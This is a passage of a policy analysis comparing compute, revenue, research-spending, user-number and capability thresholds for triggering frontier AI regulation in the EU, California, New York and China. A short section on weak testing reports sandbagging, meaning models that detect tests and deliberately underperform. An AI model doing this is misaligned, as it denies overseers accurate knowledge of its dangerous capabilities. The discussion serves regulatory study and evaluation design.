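The 88% is probably too high. It is based on the assumption that OpenAI used about 4 × 10^27 operations to train GPT-4.5, roughly 60 times Epoch AI's estimate. A run that size would cost more than $3 billion at the illustrative chip prices used earlier for New York's cost test, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5's pre-training cost around $200 million. With Epoch AI's compute figure and the same link between compute and scores, extra compute would explain about three-fifths of the improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, rather than all of it as in the original analysis.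 Mertens and colleagues repeated their work without the models whose figures came from the same doubtful source as the GPT-4.5 figure, and compute was still the main driver at the frontier.

They also left out reasoning models. That is a serious gap, because every model that advanced the frontier between late 2024 and late 2025 was a reasoning model, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). That paper, which includes reasoning models, combines results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. It finds that capability generally rises with compute.

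Individual models can be far from that trend. The table lists some of their scores next to Epoch AI's compute estimates. The scores for GPT-5, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4 come from settings that allow long reasoning.

| Model | Estimated training compute in FLOP | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Probably less than GPT-4.5 | 2.65 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 2.51 |
| o4-mini | Probably below 10^25 | 2.47 |
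| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26, speculative | 2.26 |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 2.09 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1.60 |

Grok 4 probably used more than 50 times as much training compute as o4-mini, yet the two score almost the same. GPT-4 is probably above the EU threshold of 10^25 and o4-mini below it, although o4-mini scores far higher. If risk rises with these scores, the threshold must be wrong about GPT-4, o4-mini or both. Either o4-mini needs scrutiny and the threshold misses it, or neither model needs scrutiny and the threshold covers GPT-4 unnecessarily.

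This comparison has limits. The compute figures are uncertain, and Ho and colleagues say their benchmarks probably favour mathematics and reasoning, which suits small reasoning models. Erben and colleagues add that smaller models seem to reason less flexibly across subjects, so o4-mini's score may overstate its overall ability.

### From general capability to dangerous capability

Lawmakers worry about particular abilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack, but training compute predicts these less well than it predicts overall performance. Erben and colleagues report that compute correlates weakly with average performance over many tasks and does not reliably predict performance on any single task.

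Mertens and colleagues' results in mathematics support the same conclusion. After allowing for compute, release date and developer, they ranked the major developers' models by how efficiently they turned compute into MMLU-Pro scores. A model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. On a test of hard mathematics problems the difference was 186-fold, perhaps because some developers had concentrated on mathematics. By analogy, a developer that concentrated on hacking might gain just as much, which would make compute a poor guide to hacking skills. However, Mertens and colleagues did not test hacking or biology.

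Training compute is linked to autonomy indirectly, through general capability. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long people take to do the longest tasks that the model can complete at a set success rate. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores explained 85% of the variation in time horizons (on a logarithmic scale). General capability therefore seems to be a good guide to autonomy, but compute is a worse one because models with similar compute can have very different capability scores.

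The closest evidence on cyber skills measures time rather than compute. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lag the best closed models by six to seven months on cyber tasks, so dangerous cyber skills could spread to models that anyone can download within a year of first appearing.

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) objects that training compute does not account for safety training, so two models can have the same compute even if only one refuses dangerous requests. This is true, but it is a weak argument against the EU threshold, because the Commission deliberately disregards safeguards when it classifies a model.

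### More efficient training

Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, wrote the fullest early critique of compute thresholds, calling them "shortsighted and likely to fail" because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. For example, the best score by a small model on a public leaderboard rose from 39% to 77% in two years. Meta's Llama-3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters.

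These comparisons use the number of parameters, though, and a small model can still take a lot of compute to train. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes as much compute as training one with 120 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), which analysed more than 5,000 open models, has the same limitation. The studies by Mertens and Ho measure compute directly.

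| Study | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Puri | Parameters needed for an average score of 35% on six benchmarks | About 10 times fewer within a year |
| Mertens and colleagues | Compute needed for a given MMLU-Pro score, counting only techniques shared across the industry | 7.5 times less in late 2024 than in early 2023 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Compute of the smallest major-developer model to score 15% on MMLU-Pro | 50 times less in just over two years |
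| Ho and colleagues | Compute needed for a given overall capability | About 6 times less each year, with a range of 1 to 50 |

Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations. If the compute needed falls sixfold each year, another developer could reproduce the ability with 10^26 operations after about 11 months and with 10^25 after about 26 months. From then on, new models with the ability could fall below every compute threshold in the three laws. If the compute needed falls 50-fold each year, it would reach those two levels after five months and one year. At the bottom of the estimated range, the compute needed would never fall that far. The range is so wide because Ho and colleagues could estimate the effect of compute from only three families of Llama models. They also excluded distilled models, which could reach these levels sooner.

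One reply is that developers usually use efficiency gains to train larger models, as Erben and colleagues point out, so the leading models stay above the thresholds. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear in them first. GPT-5 seems to be an exception, but it is very likely still above the EU threshold.

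The argument works when a danger first appears, which is when a regulator most needs warning. It works less well afterwards, because a model that can help someone make a weapon is still dangerous after a better one comes out. Heim and Koessler note that society may adapt in the meantime, for instance by using AI for defence, but this could take longer than the 11 or 26 months in the example.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) offers another reply. Earlier research had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main innovations of that period, and estimated that all the innovations together reduced the compute needed at that scale by less than a factor of 100. The transformer, the design behind today's language models,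 saved the most. It needed about 8 times less compute than the older design to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one.

On this evidence, small developers gain much less from efficiency than the headline figure suggests, and companies that already use a lot of compute gain the most. But the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the results for larger models are extrapolated. The study also covers only pre-training, whereas some of the savings that Mertens and colleagues found come from copying a stronger "teacher" model. It is good evidence that small laboratories will struggle to build a powerful model from scratch with little compute, but they may be able to build one by copying a stronger model.

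### Distillation and reuse

*Beyond Training* summarises four ways, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, for a model to have frontier capabilities but stay below a compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse components of existing models, expand a trained model into a larger one, or let the model do more computation when people use it.

The EU's counting rules cover much of this reuse, because they include the compute behind any weights that go into a new model. But they leave out the parent model's training in distillation, because the new model needs none of the parent's weights. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes distillation as separating a model's capabilities from the original training run.

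Some useful skills also take very little extra training. Erben and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a mathematics test rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning that used about 2% of its original training compute. The test measures only one narrow skill, but dangerous skills may also be narrow.

A defender of thresholds can reply that the parent model will often be above the threshold, so testing it should reveal most of what models derived from it can do. Heim and Koessler similarly see no need to evaluate every minor variant of a model that its developer has already tested. Relying on the parent's tests is reasonable when one company makes both models and keeps its safeguards on each, but much less reassuring when another company distils the model and leaves the safeguards out, or when no law required anyone to test the parent.

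### Computation at the time of use

A model can also perform better after training if it works on a problem for longer, or makes many attempts and picks the best. Hooker cites an estimate that such techniques, and others that add little training compute, improve performance as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20 would. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with 2.5 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, and its legal status would not change.

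Heim and Koessler accept the estimate but don't think it is a reason to abandon compute thresholds. They expect these techniques to improve most models, and some to improve large models more, so models should still rank in roughly the same order. A regulator could also allow for future improvements by setting the threshold about ten times lower.

That was a fair answer in mid-2024, before reasoning models appeared. By late 2025, Ho and colleagues ranked two small reasoning models, o1-mini and o3-mini, above GPT-4.5. In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute. The 2025 study, which Heim co-wrote, recommends counting later training too. It reports that DeepSeek spent about 20% of R1's compute on post-training and got disproportionately large gains in reasoning. It also acknowledges that the correlation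 between pre-training compute and capability has weakened.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) observes that performance often plateaus as a model uses more compute to answer questions, and that a model like GPT-4 might waste most of the extra compute if given 100,000 times the usual amount. But the paper still considers the use of extra compute at this stage a big challenge for thresholds. Counting that compute towards the threshold would not solve the problem, because the total would depend on the user. The same model could be below the threshold for someone who asks it for a recipe and above it for someone who has it work on one problem for a month.

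### Biological tools and small models

Specialised biological models are the clearest example of what a general compute threshold misses. Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024 that tools such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, generally need about 100 times less training compute than general-purpose models. The quality of the specialised tools' data matters much more, and researchers know little about how these tools' abilities grow with compute.

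President Biden's executive order tried to cover such models with a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Hooker found that xTrimoPGLM exceeded this threshold sixfold but did not appear to pose a markedly different risk from earlier models. Hooker also found that Galactica, which can work with biological sequences too, would probably have fallen outside the threshold because most of its training data was not biological.

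The EU, Californian and New York laws have no such threshold, and lowering their general ones would not help much. A tool that only handles proteins is unlikely to count as a general-purpose or foundation model, so even the Commission's power to designate models probably doesn't extend to it. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether compute thresholds make sense for biology, partly because a threshold low enough to include these tools would cover a great many developers. If their doubts are justified, lawmakers who want to cover biological tools will need another kind of trigger.

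Puri argues that rules aimed at high-compute models also miss small ones that people can use for fraud, disinformation and voice cloning. He broke real campaigns into tasks, such as writing a post or generating a few seconds of speech, and estimated the computing power that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters would need to reproduce them. By his estimate, ten older data-centre chips, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would be enough for any of the campaigns. He concedes that nobody has fully shown that models this small are good enough.

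Lowering compute limits would be a bad way to stop such campaigns, because the ordinary business and research uses that Puri examined needed even more computing power. Most of these harms are also outside the purpose of frontier laws. A voice-cloning scam that takes a family's savings is a serious crime, but it falls far short of California's definition of catastrophic risk. Criminal law applies to such a scam whatever model the fraudster used.

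### False alarms

The most common false alarms are old models that were once at the frontier. GPT-4 is probably above the EU threshold, though much smaller models now outperform it. Erben and colleagues think the threshold now captures many previous-generation models that probably pose no systemic risk, which is one reason they would raise it. The number of models above it will keep growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 by the end of 2028.

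Some models use a lot of compute for reasons that have little to do with danger. If a developer merges two separately trained models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each, the total could be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, even though the merged model is not twice as capable. Hooker points out that a model also needs more compute for each language it covers. A developer that serves 100 languages could therefore cross the threshold before a competitor with an equally capable English-only model.

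These errors waste money and the regulator's time, but they are fairly easy to correct. An EU provider can contest its classification, though it must meet its duties in the meantime. California and New York have no such procedure, but they require less of developers, and their higher threshold covers fewer old models.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler's main answer to Hooker is that she misunderstands what thresholds are for. They argue that a threshold should pick out models for a closer look, and test results should then determine which precautions those models need. They compare this to how the US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a pollutant's concentration exceeds a set level before starting a full risk assessment.

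If the only consequence of crossing the compute threshold is a round of tests, it matters less that some of the models above it turn out to be harmless. But the tests can't catch dangerous models below the threshold, because developers test only the models that cross it.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) suggests a way around this, in which compute sets "a floor, not a ceiling". High compute alone would put a model in a stricter tier, but a model with low compute could also be put there if it scored high enough on benchmarks or tests for dangerous abilities. The EU comes close to this, because the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP. California and New York have no equivalent, so test results can't bring a model below their threshold into scope. The first-filter defence is therefore considerably stronger for the EU's law than for theirs, at least if the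 Commission uses its power.

Erben and colleagues defend a more modest use of compute, which is to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time rather than to track a fixed level of capability. This fits the evidence better, since compute matters most at the frontier. It is still imperfect, because a ranking by compute would probably have put GPT-4.5 above GPT-5. The present EU threshold also doesn't work this way, since it must now cover well over 33 models.

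Critics of compute thresholds have not found a replacement that can be applied as early. Hooker would rely on an index that combines several measures of performance, and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper based on her essay, also asks for alternative or complementary measures. But nobody can measure a model's performance before it exists, so compute is hard to replace for duties that apply before or during training, such as notifying a regulator or protecting the weights from theft. The case for relying on compute alone is much weaker once the model is finished, because its developer can then test what it does.

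## Should the law look at the model, the company or the service?

The best trigger depends on the harm a legislature wants to prevent. A trigger based on the model suits dangers that come from its abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon. A trigger based on the company suits dangers that come from how it operates, such as poor security. A trigger based on the service suits harms that grow with the number of users, such as misleading answers about an election. A law can also combine triggers, and whether it requires all of them or any one of them can matter as much as which triggers it uses.

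### Four kinds of threshold

Bommasani and colleagues sort thresholds by what they measure and give a precedent from another field for each kind. California's legislators drew on their report when they wrote SB 53.

| What the threshold measures | Example for AI | Precedent elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | US workplace rules partly exempt businesses with 10 or fewer employees from logging injuries |
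| The cost of the model | Training compute | US clean air rules require permits for plants that emit more than a set tonnage of pollutants |
| The model itself | Score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities | US law limits the lead in children's products to 100 parts per million |
| Impact on the public | Number of commercial users | The EU's Digital Services Act has stricter duties for platforms with 45 million monthly users |

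Their main advice is to match the threshold to the law's purpose. A legislature that wants to protect start-ups can exempt companies with few staff or little revenue. If it fears misuse of particular abilities, it should look at test results, and if it fears large-scale disruption, it should look at how widely people use the model.

The choice can depend on how early anyone knows the figure, how easily they can measure it, and whether outsiders can check it. Outside checks matter most when companies decide for themselves whether a law covers them. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York AI rule that let companies do this and may have failed as a result.

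Bommasani and colleagues advise against general-purpose company measures such as headcount. DeepSeek is a small company with very influential models, and even OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are fairly small by conventional measures. A headcount test could miss them and cover a huge company in another industry that is only experimenting with AI. For safety laws, they find risk tests and real-world impact more promising, but consider neither fully workable yet. People still disagree about which risk tests to trust, and the developer of an open-weight model may not know who uses it.

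SB 53 followed this advice only in part. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) presented the bill's revenue test as a response to the doubts about compute raised in the report, and took the original figure of $100 million from a proposal by Anthropic. But those doubts were mostly about how poorly compute predicts risk, and a revenue test doesn't improve the prediction. It only excludes some of the companies that meet the compute test. The revenue test makes sense as protection for start-ups, the committee's other reason for it.

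### The case for regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that frontier laws should cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare two ways American law handles risky products. Drug regulation focuses on each drug, because what a drugmaker does after a pill leaves the factory rarely makes that pill more dangerous. Much of financial regulation focuses on the institution, because a failure inside a bank can quickly make a safe product risky. They think AI is more like banking, since models change quickly and their safety depends on how the developer runs and monitors them.

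Some risks don't come from any single model. A developer might fail to protect a valuable training method, which a foreign government could steal and use to build its own powerful models. An employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Two models might also be more dangerous together than apart. Suppose one is a highly capable agent with no knowledge of dangerous biology, and the other is much weaker but has learned from private data on biological threats. Testing each model separately could miss what they can do together.

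Regulating the company also avoids having to decide when an updated model becomes a new one, a question the European Commission has struggled with. A developer could report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities it has found in the models it is training, storing or running. Between those reports, it would also report big decisions, whether it called the result a new model, an update or a new system.

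These arguments support company-wide duties more clearly than a company-based trigger. A law could identify a developer by the compute it used for one model and then regulate security, staff vetting and internal decisions across the whole company. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this as a sensible intermediate step. SB 53 partly does this, because it requires a large developer's framework to cover cybersecurity and internal governance, though only in connection with its frontier models.

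Ball and Ramakrishnan's better argument for a company-based trigger is that it should stay accurate for longer, because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than training methods do and is easier for legislators to follow. In 2025, they estimated that five to ten American companies were at the frontier.

One objection to a company-level spending threshold is that a developer could split its spending among subsidiaries to keep each below the threshold. Courts and regulators already deal with this tactic in banking, bankruptcy and labour law, and with so few companies involved, an attempt would be easy to spot. SB 53 addresses it by adding affiliates' revenue to the developer's own.

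The other, more serious objection is that a law aimed at the biggest developers will miss dangerous models if dangerous abilities spread well behind the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. They put more weight on making critical infrastructure harder to attack, because strict controls on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international coordination. Compute thresholds have the same weakness, so the objection is a poor reason to prefer them to a company test.

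### Revenue or research spending?

SB 53 measures a company by its revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan illustrate a different test, which would cover a developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development (R&D) for broadly capable AI models in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

A revenue test and a spending test differ most for a laboratory with a lot of investment but few sales. By April 2025, Safe Superintelligence, a company co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had reportedly raised about $3 billion without releasing a product. If it has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, which is not publicly known, it would have only SB 53's lighter duties until the year after its revenue passed $500 million. A spending test could cover the company before it sold anything.

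xAI shows how far apart the two measures can be. Its own revenue was reportedly about $107 million in the third quarter of 2025, an annual rate of around $430 million, while it reportedly spent $7.8 billion in cash in the first nine months of that year. *SB 53 FAQs*, written when the bill's threshold was still $100 million, named xAI and OpenAI as the only developers known to meet both the compute and revenue tests. On its own sales, xAI might well have dropped out when legislators raised the figure to $500 million. It now passes easily because SpaceX's revenue counts too.

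Meta, by contrast, passes the revenue test because of sales that have little to do with its models. Its revenue was about $164.5 billion in 2024, almost all from advertising.

*More on SB 53*, a critique written while the bill was pending, argues that a developer's revenue has nothing to do with the danger its model poses, since a model trained with 10^26 operations is no safer when a small company makes it. The critique also counts about 9,100 American companies with sales above $500 million, including banks, hospital systems and retailers, and argues that the bill would discourage them from building their own frontier models.

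The first objection is right if the aim is to measure risk. But the second matters little in practice because, according to the critique itself, nearly all of these companies are likely to license a model from someone else, since that is far cheaper.

Thresholds can also discourage growth. The critique compares SB 53 to a French rule that applies at fifty employees and distorts how firms grow. Brookings reports concerns that developers will stay just below the compute threshold or restructure to avoid the revenue threshold. SB 53 probably has little effect on revenue, because its heavier duties mostly concern disclosure and few laboratories would turn down $50 million in sales to avoid writing a safety framework.

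Outsourcing may be a bigger problem. Suppose a technology company with $80 billion of revenue pays an independent laboratory with $200 million of revenue to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. If the technology company doesn't control the laboratory and didn't itself train the model, neither company would seem to have the heavier duties, so the technology company would get a frontier model without anyone having to publish an assessment of its catastrophic risks.

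R&D spending is a better measure than revenue of which AI companies can afford to comply. A laboratory that spends $1 billion a year on research can pay a few people to write a safety framework, whatever its sales. But R&D spending is harder to check. A company like Google would have to separate its work on general-purpose models from its other research, and divide the cost of engineers who improve both a model and a search product. Revenue is a standard accounting figure that auditors already check at listed companies.

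Replacing the compute test with the $1 billion spending test would also exempt some frontier developers that SB 53 now covers. At the illustrative chip prices used earlier, a training run of 10^26 operations costs no more than about $139 million. A company could complete one such run, spend three times that amount on experiments and salaries, and still be well below $1 billion.

### What service tests catch and miss

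China's rule for services that can influence public opinion covers many small models that fall below every compute threshold. This makes sense if the concern is what a chatbot tells people, because a small model with 50 million users can mislead far more people than a large one with 500.

Outsiders can also check a service test fairly easily. An official can open an app and confirm that the public can use it, but can't see how many operations its developer used in training. The Chinese test can apply before launch because it has no minimum number of users.

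The main gap in a service test is that it misses powerful models the public does not use, such as one that a company uses only to trade on financial markets. The test is poorly suited to the dangers of theft and loss of control, which exist whether or not the public uses the model.

A related problem with laws that regulate particular uses of AI is that they can place duties on businesses that didn't build the system. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required impact assessments and risk plans for AI systems that affect people's access to jobs, loans and other opportunities. On their reading, a small business that advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because an algorithm would decide who saw the advertisement. The business would also have had to answer technical questions about that algorithm. They add that users can rarely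 detect a dangerous tendency that a model acquired in training.

China's registration procedure avoids some of this burden by letting companies that build on a filed model rely on its developer's filing. Most of the testing then falls to the developer, which knows the model best.

### ChatGPT and the 45 million users

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has a much simpler test, based on user numbers. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) describes this as a first for an AI chatbot. According to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, ChatGPT had a reported 159 million users for the six months to March 2026, about three and a half times the threshold.

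That figure covers only people who use ChatGPT's search function, as Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. ChatGPT's total audience is larger, because many conversations involve no web search. The DSA's strictest duties apply only to platforms and search engines, so a chatbot with 100 million users that neither searches the web nor hosts other people's posts might not be subject to them.

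It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, says it covers the part that retrieves information but not the part that chats. But OpenAI must assess risks from its search service and "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may be one of those systems. They argue that even if it isn't, the assessment must examine how the underlying model selects, ranks and cites sources.

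From January 2027, OpenAI will have to assess and reduce risks, including those to elections, public health, children and media pluralism. It must also undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. These duties apply to the service regardless of the size of its model. If OpenAI replaced the model behind ChatGPT with one a tenth of the size, the designation would remain. If it offered its most capable model only to 500 businesses through an API, the DSA's user test would not cover that model.

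User numbers matter less under the AI Act than under the DSA. They are one of several factors in designation, so ChatGPT's popularity would not settle whether the models behind it belong in the AI Act's stricter class. That class is for models with exceptional capabilities, while the DSA mainly addresses the harm a service can do by reaching a large public.

Tests based on user numbers also tend to apply late. The Commission was considering a DSA designation for ChatGPT in October 2025, more than a year before the duties begin. That delay may be tolerable for harms that build up gradually, but it would be much less so for a model that could help someone make a weapon on the day it is released.

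### Combining triggers with "and" or "or"

Most of SB 53's requirements apply only to developers that meet both the compute and revenue tests (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). This "and" rule keeps the number of covered companies small, but a developer can avoid the heavier duties by staying below either threshold. An "or" rule would miss only the developers that both tests miss, but it would also cover those that either test wrongly includes.

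Four hypothetical companies show the difference:

- A research laboratory has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. It has $20 million of revenue, spends $2 billion a year on AI research and offers no public service.
- A companion app has 60 million users in the EU. Its model took 2 × 10^24 operations, and the company has $90 million of revenue and a research budget of $30 million.
- A cybersecurity start-up has distilled a model that is exceptionally good at breaking into computer systems. Training took 4 × 10^24 operations, and the start-up has 300 customers, $15 million of revenue and a research budget of $40 million.
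- A supermarket chain has $50 billion of revenue and trains no AI models.

The table applies California's compute and revenue thresholds, Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion spending test, and a threshold of 45 million users for any AI service.

| Rule | Laboratory | Companion app | Cyber start-up | Supermarket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute **and** revenue | No | No | No | No |
| Compute **or** revenue | Yes | No | No | Yes |
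| Compute **or** research spending | Yes | No | No | No |
| Compute **or** research spending **or** users | Yes | Yes | No | No |

California's heavier duties follow the first rule, so they cover none of the four. Changing "and" to "or" would cover the laboratory, but also the supermarket and thousands of companies like it. Revenue can reasonably narrow a law's scope, but it can't justify coverage by itself because high sales are not a sign of dangerous AI. Compute, research spending and user numbers each give some reason for concern, so they are better suited to an "or" rule.

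The last rule covers both the laboratory and the companion app, but giving them the same duties would be wasteful. The app's model is unlikely to need tests for help with biological weapons, and the laboratory has no users whose emotional dependence it could study. A better design would require security and dangerous-capability assessments when compute or research spending is high, and checks on content and users' wellbeing when the audience is large. The EU already does something like this by applying the AI Act to OpenAI's models and the DSA to ChatGPT.

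No combination in the table covers the cybersecurity start-up, although its model may be the most immediately dangerous of the four. The start-up is small by every measure that a regulator could apply without testing the model. Lowering the thresholds enough to include it would also bring in many harmless companies. The EU could designate the model if its capabilities matched those of the most advanced models, but the Commission would first have to find out what the model can do.

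## Can capability be the trigger if only testing reveals it?

Capability can determine which precautions a tested model needs, but it works badly as the only trigger for the duty to test. A developer would have to test its model to find out whether the law required a test. Several approaches avoid this problem, but all of them require effort on models that mostly turn out to be harmless.

### The circular argument

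Suppose a law requires developers to test dangerous models and leaves all other models alone. The objection to it has three steps:

1. A developer has to test a model only if the model is dangerous.
2. Nobody knows whether a model is dangerous until someone tests it.
3. A developer that never tests its model therefore never learns that it had to.

A law can coherently make capability the trigger for testing, but nobody knows whether the duty applies until the model is tested. Similarly, a landlord can have a duty to replace lead pipes that nobody has inspected, but the landlord has no reason to replace them and the authorities have no reason to call.

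The second step is the weakest. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) accepts a softer version of it, arguing that tying scrutiny to capabilities would be more direct but that people often learn of them only after training or even deployment. Developers do know some things earlier, such as how much compute they plan to use and how well similar models have done. Most of the solutions rely on this kind of evidence.

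In the EU, the capability condition in Article 51 creates this circularity. A model belongs to the stricter class as soon as it has high-impact capabilities, even if its provider has not noticed. The provider also has to know how good other companies' models are, because the standard is set by the most advanced models. The compute presumption avoids both problems, since a provider can work out its training compute before the run starts. For now, compute determines nearly all classifications, although the definition is based on capabilities and European Parliament Research describes the Act as regulating general-purpose models "according to their capabilities".

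California and New York don't use capability to decide which models and developers are covered, so they avoid the circularity. Capability matters only later, when a large developer sets thresholds in its own safety framework. The EU's voluntary code of practice works in much the same way. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, providers that sign must define risk tiers by what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached, and describe the safeguards each tier would need. These providers already have to test, so the requirement isn't circular. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends this division of labour and says that compute and capability thresholds can't replace each other.

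A capability trigger also comes too late for some duties. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of rules on training data, which a developer can hardly follow if it learns after deployment that they applied.

### Reasons not to look

A hypothetical example shows how weak the incentive to test can be. Developers release 200 models in a year, and 5 of them are dangerous. Full testing costs 100 units per model, and a developer that finds a danger must spend another 1,000 on precautions. A developer that knows nothing about its model's risk faces a 2.5% chance that the model is dangerous, so testing costs it 125 units on average, including precautions. If it doesn't test, it pays only when the model is dangerous and the regulator finds out. If the regulator discovers one dangerous model in ten, the fine would have to exceed 50,000 units for testing to be cheaper.

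Real developers have other reasons to test, since an accident could ruin them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that competition, reputation and the law lead most leading developers to do some safety testing, but it found outside testing uneven. OpenAI and Anthropic had lasting relationships with outside evaluators, while Meta, Mistral and xAI were less consistent. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of Chinese models before release.

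A developer can also test its model without much rigor. Outside evaluators don't fully solve this problem, because developers negotiate the terms of each evaluation and evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access to the next model. Brundage and colleagues worry that this could lead evaluators to soften their findings. They also see a risk of rubber-stamping when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they assess, as happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis.

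### How weak testing hides abilities

A test measures what a model does under particular conditions, which may be much less than it can do. A model that refuses every question about nerve agents scores zero on a nerve agent test, but anyone who removes the refusals gets whatever it knows. A model may also do badly because the tester gave it no tools or too little time, or because of a bug in the test software. Heim and Koessler note that small changes in wording can change a model's output a great deal, and that results depend on when in development the model is tested.

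In the Joint Research Centre's example, a tester who skipped the cheap fine-tuning would have understated the small model's mathematics score by about a third.

A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* describes such cases, and the EU code's definition of deception includes detecting a test and deliberately doing worse on it.

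The code has fairly demanding rules against weak testing. Providers must draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the relevant criminals or attackers could, and test it with the tools it will have in use. Testers should have a version with as few safeguards as possible, and at least 20 business days for most evaluations. However, these rules apply only to providers whose models are already in the stricter class, so they don't stop a developer outside the class from testing its model weakly and concluding that the model belongs outside too.

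### A cheap filter, then a second screen

The usual solution is to start with something that is easy to measure without testing the model. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) describes compute thresholds as only an initial filter. The example of 200 invented models shows what a reasonably good filter would achieve, but how accurate compute is as a filter is a separate question.

Testing all 200 models costs 20,000 units and, if the tests are perfect, finds all 5 dangerous ones. A filter that flags 30 models, 4 of them dangerous, cuts the cost to 3,000 but misses one dangerous model. Fully testing the other 170 to find it would cost another 17,000.

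A second screen can do this for much less. Suppose a short automated benchmark costs 1 unit per model. It flags 10 of the 170 models that the filter passed over, including the dangerous one, and 12 of the 30 that the filter flagged, 3 of which are dangerous.

| Scheme | Models fully tested | Total cost | Dangerous models found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test everything | 200 | 20,000 | 5 |
| Compute filter only | 30 | 3,000 | 4 |
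| Compute filter, then screen the other 170 | 40 | 4,170 | 5 |
| Compute filter, then screen the flagged 30 | 12 | 1,230 | 3 |
| Screen only | 22 | 2,400 | 4 |

Using the screen to catch models that the filter missed takes 1,170 more units and finds the missing dangerous model. Requiring both the filter and the screen to flag a model saves 1,770 units but loses a dangerous model that the filter had caught. If a dangerous model can do serious harm, the first approach seems worth the extra units, and the saving from the second does not seem worth the risk.

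The screen alone does slightly better here than the compute filter, because it finds as many dangerous models for less money. But it only works once there is a model to test, and a developer can weaken its own test result much more easily than it can hide a few months of computing.

The screen helps only if it catches models that the compute filter misses. If the filter misses a small model with unusual skill in biology, a benchmark of general knowledge would probably miss it too, and the extra money would be wasted. The screen therefore has to test for the specific dangers that compute doesn't reveal. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest using several thresholds, any one of which would be a sufficient trigger, with one for general ability and others for particular kinds of risk.

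The screen avoids the circle because every developer has to run it, whether or not its model is dangerous. The main drawback is the burden on developers who would otherwise have no duties. If screening extended a law from 30 models to 200, the developers of the other 170 would have to run a test, keep records and perhaps answer questions about them. None of the four laws requires such general screening for dangerous capabilities. The EU code does require "lighter-touch" evaluations, for instance when training reaches a certain amount of compute, with a fuller assessment if the results call for it, but again only for models already in the class. The European Commission says it will keep looking for measures of capability that smaller companies can use with relative ease, and a general screening duty would need such a measure.

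### Forecasting from smaller models

When a provider wants to leave the stricter class, the Commission already accepts forecasts based on smaller models. A law could also use such forecasts to bring models into scope. Suppose a developer's test models score 30, 42 and 54 points when trained with 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 12 points, so a model trained with 10^25 FLOP should score about 66. If the legal threshold were a forecast score of 60, the developer would know before training began that the model was covered.

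This suits duties that must start early, such as security. It is less reliable for the abilities lawmakers fear most, because compute predicts particular skills less well than overall performance. The forecast also depends on the developer's own data. When the evaluator METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it extrapolated OpenAI's future capabilities partly from information the company had shared privately, according to Brundage and colleagues. An outsider without that information would have had less evidence for a forecast.

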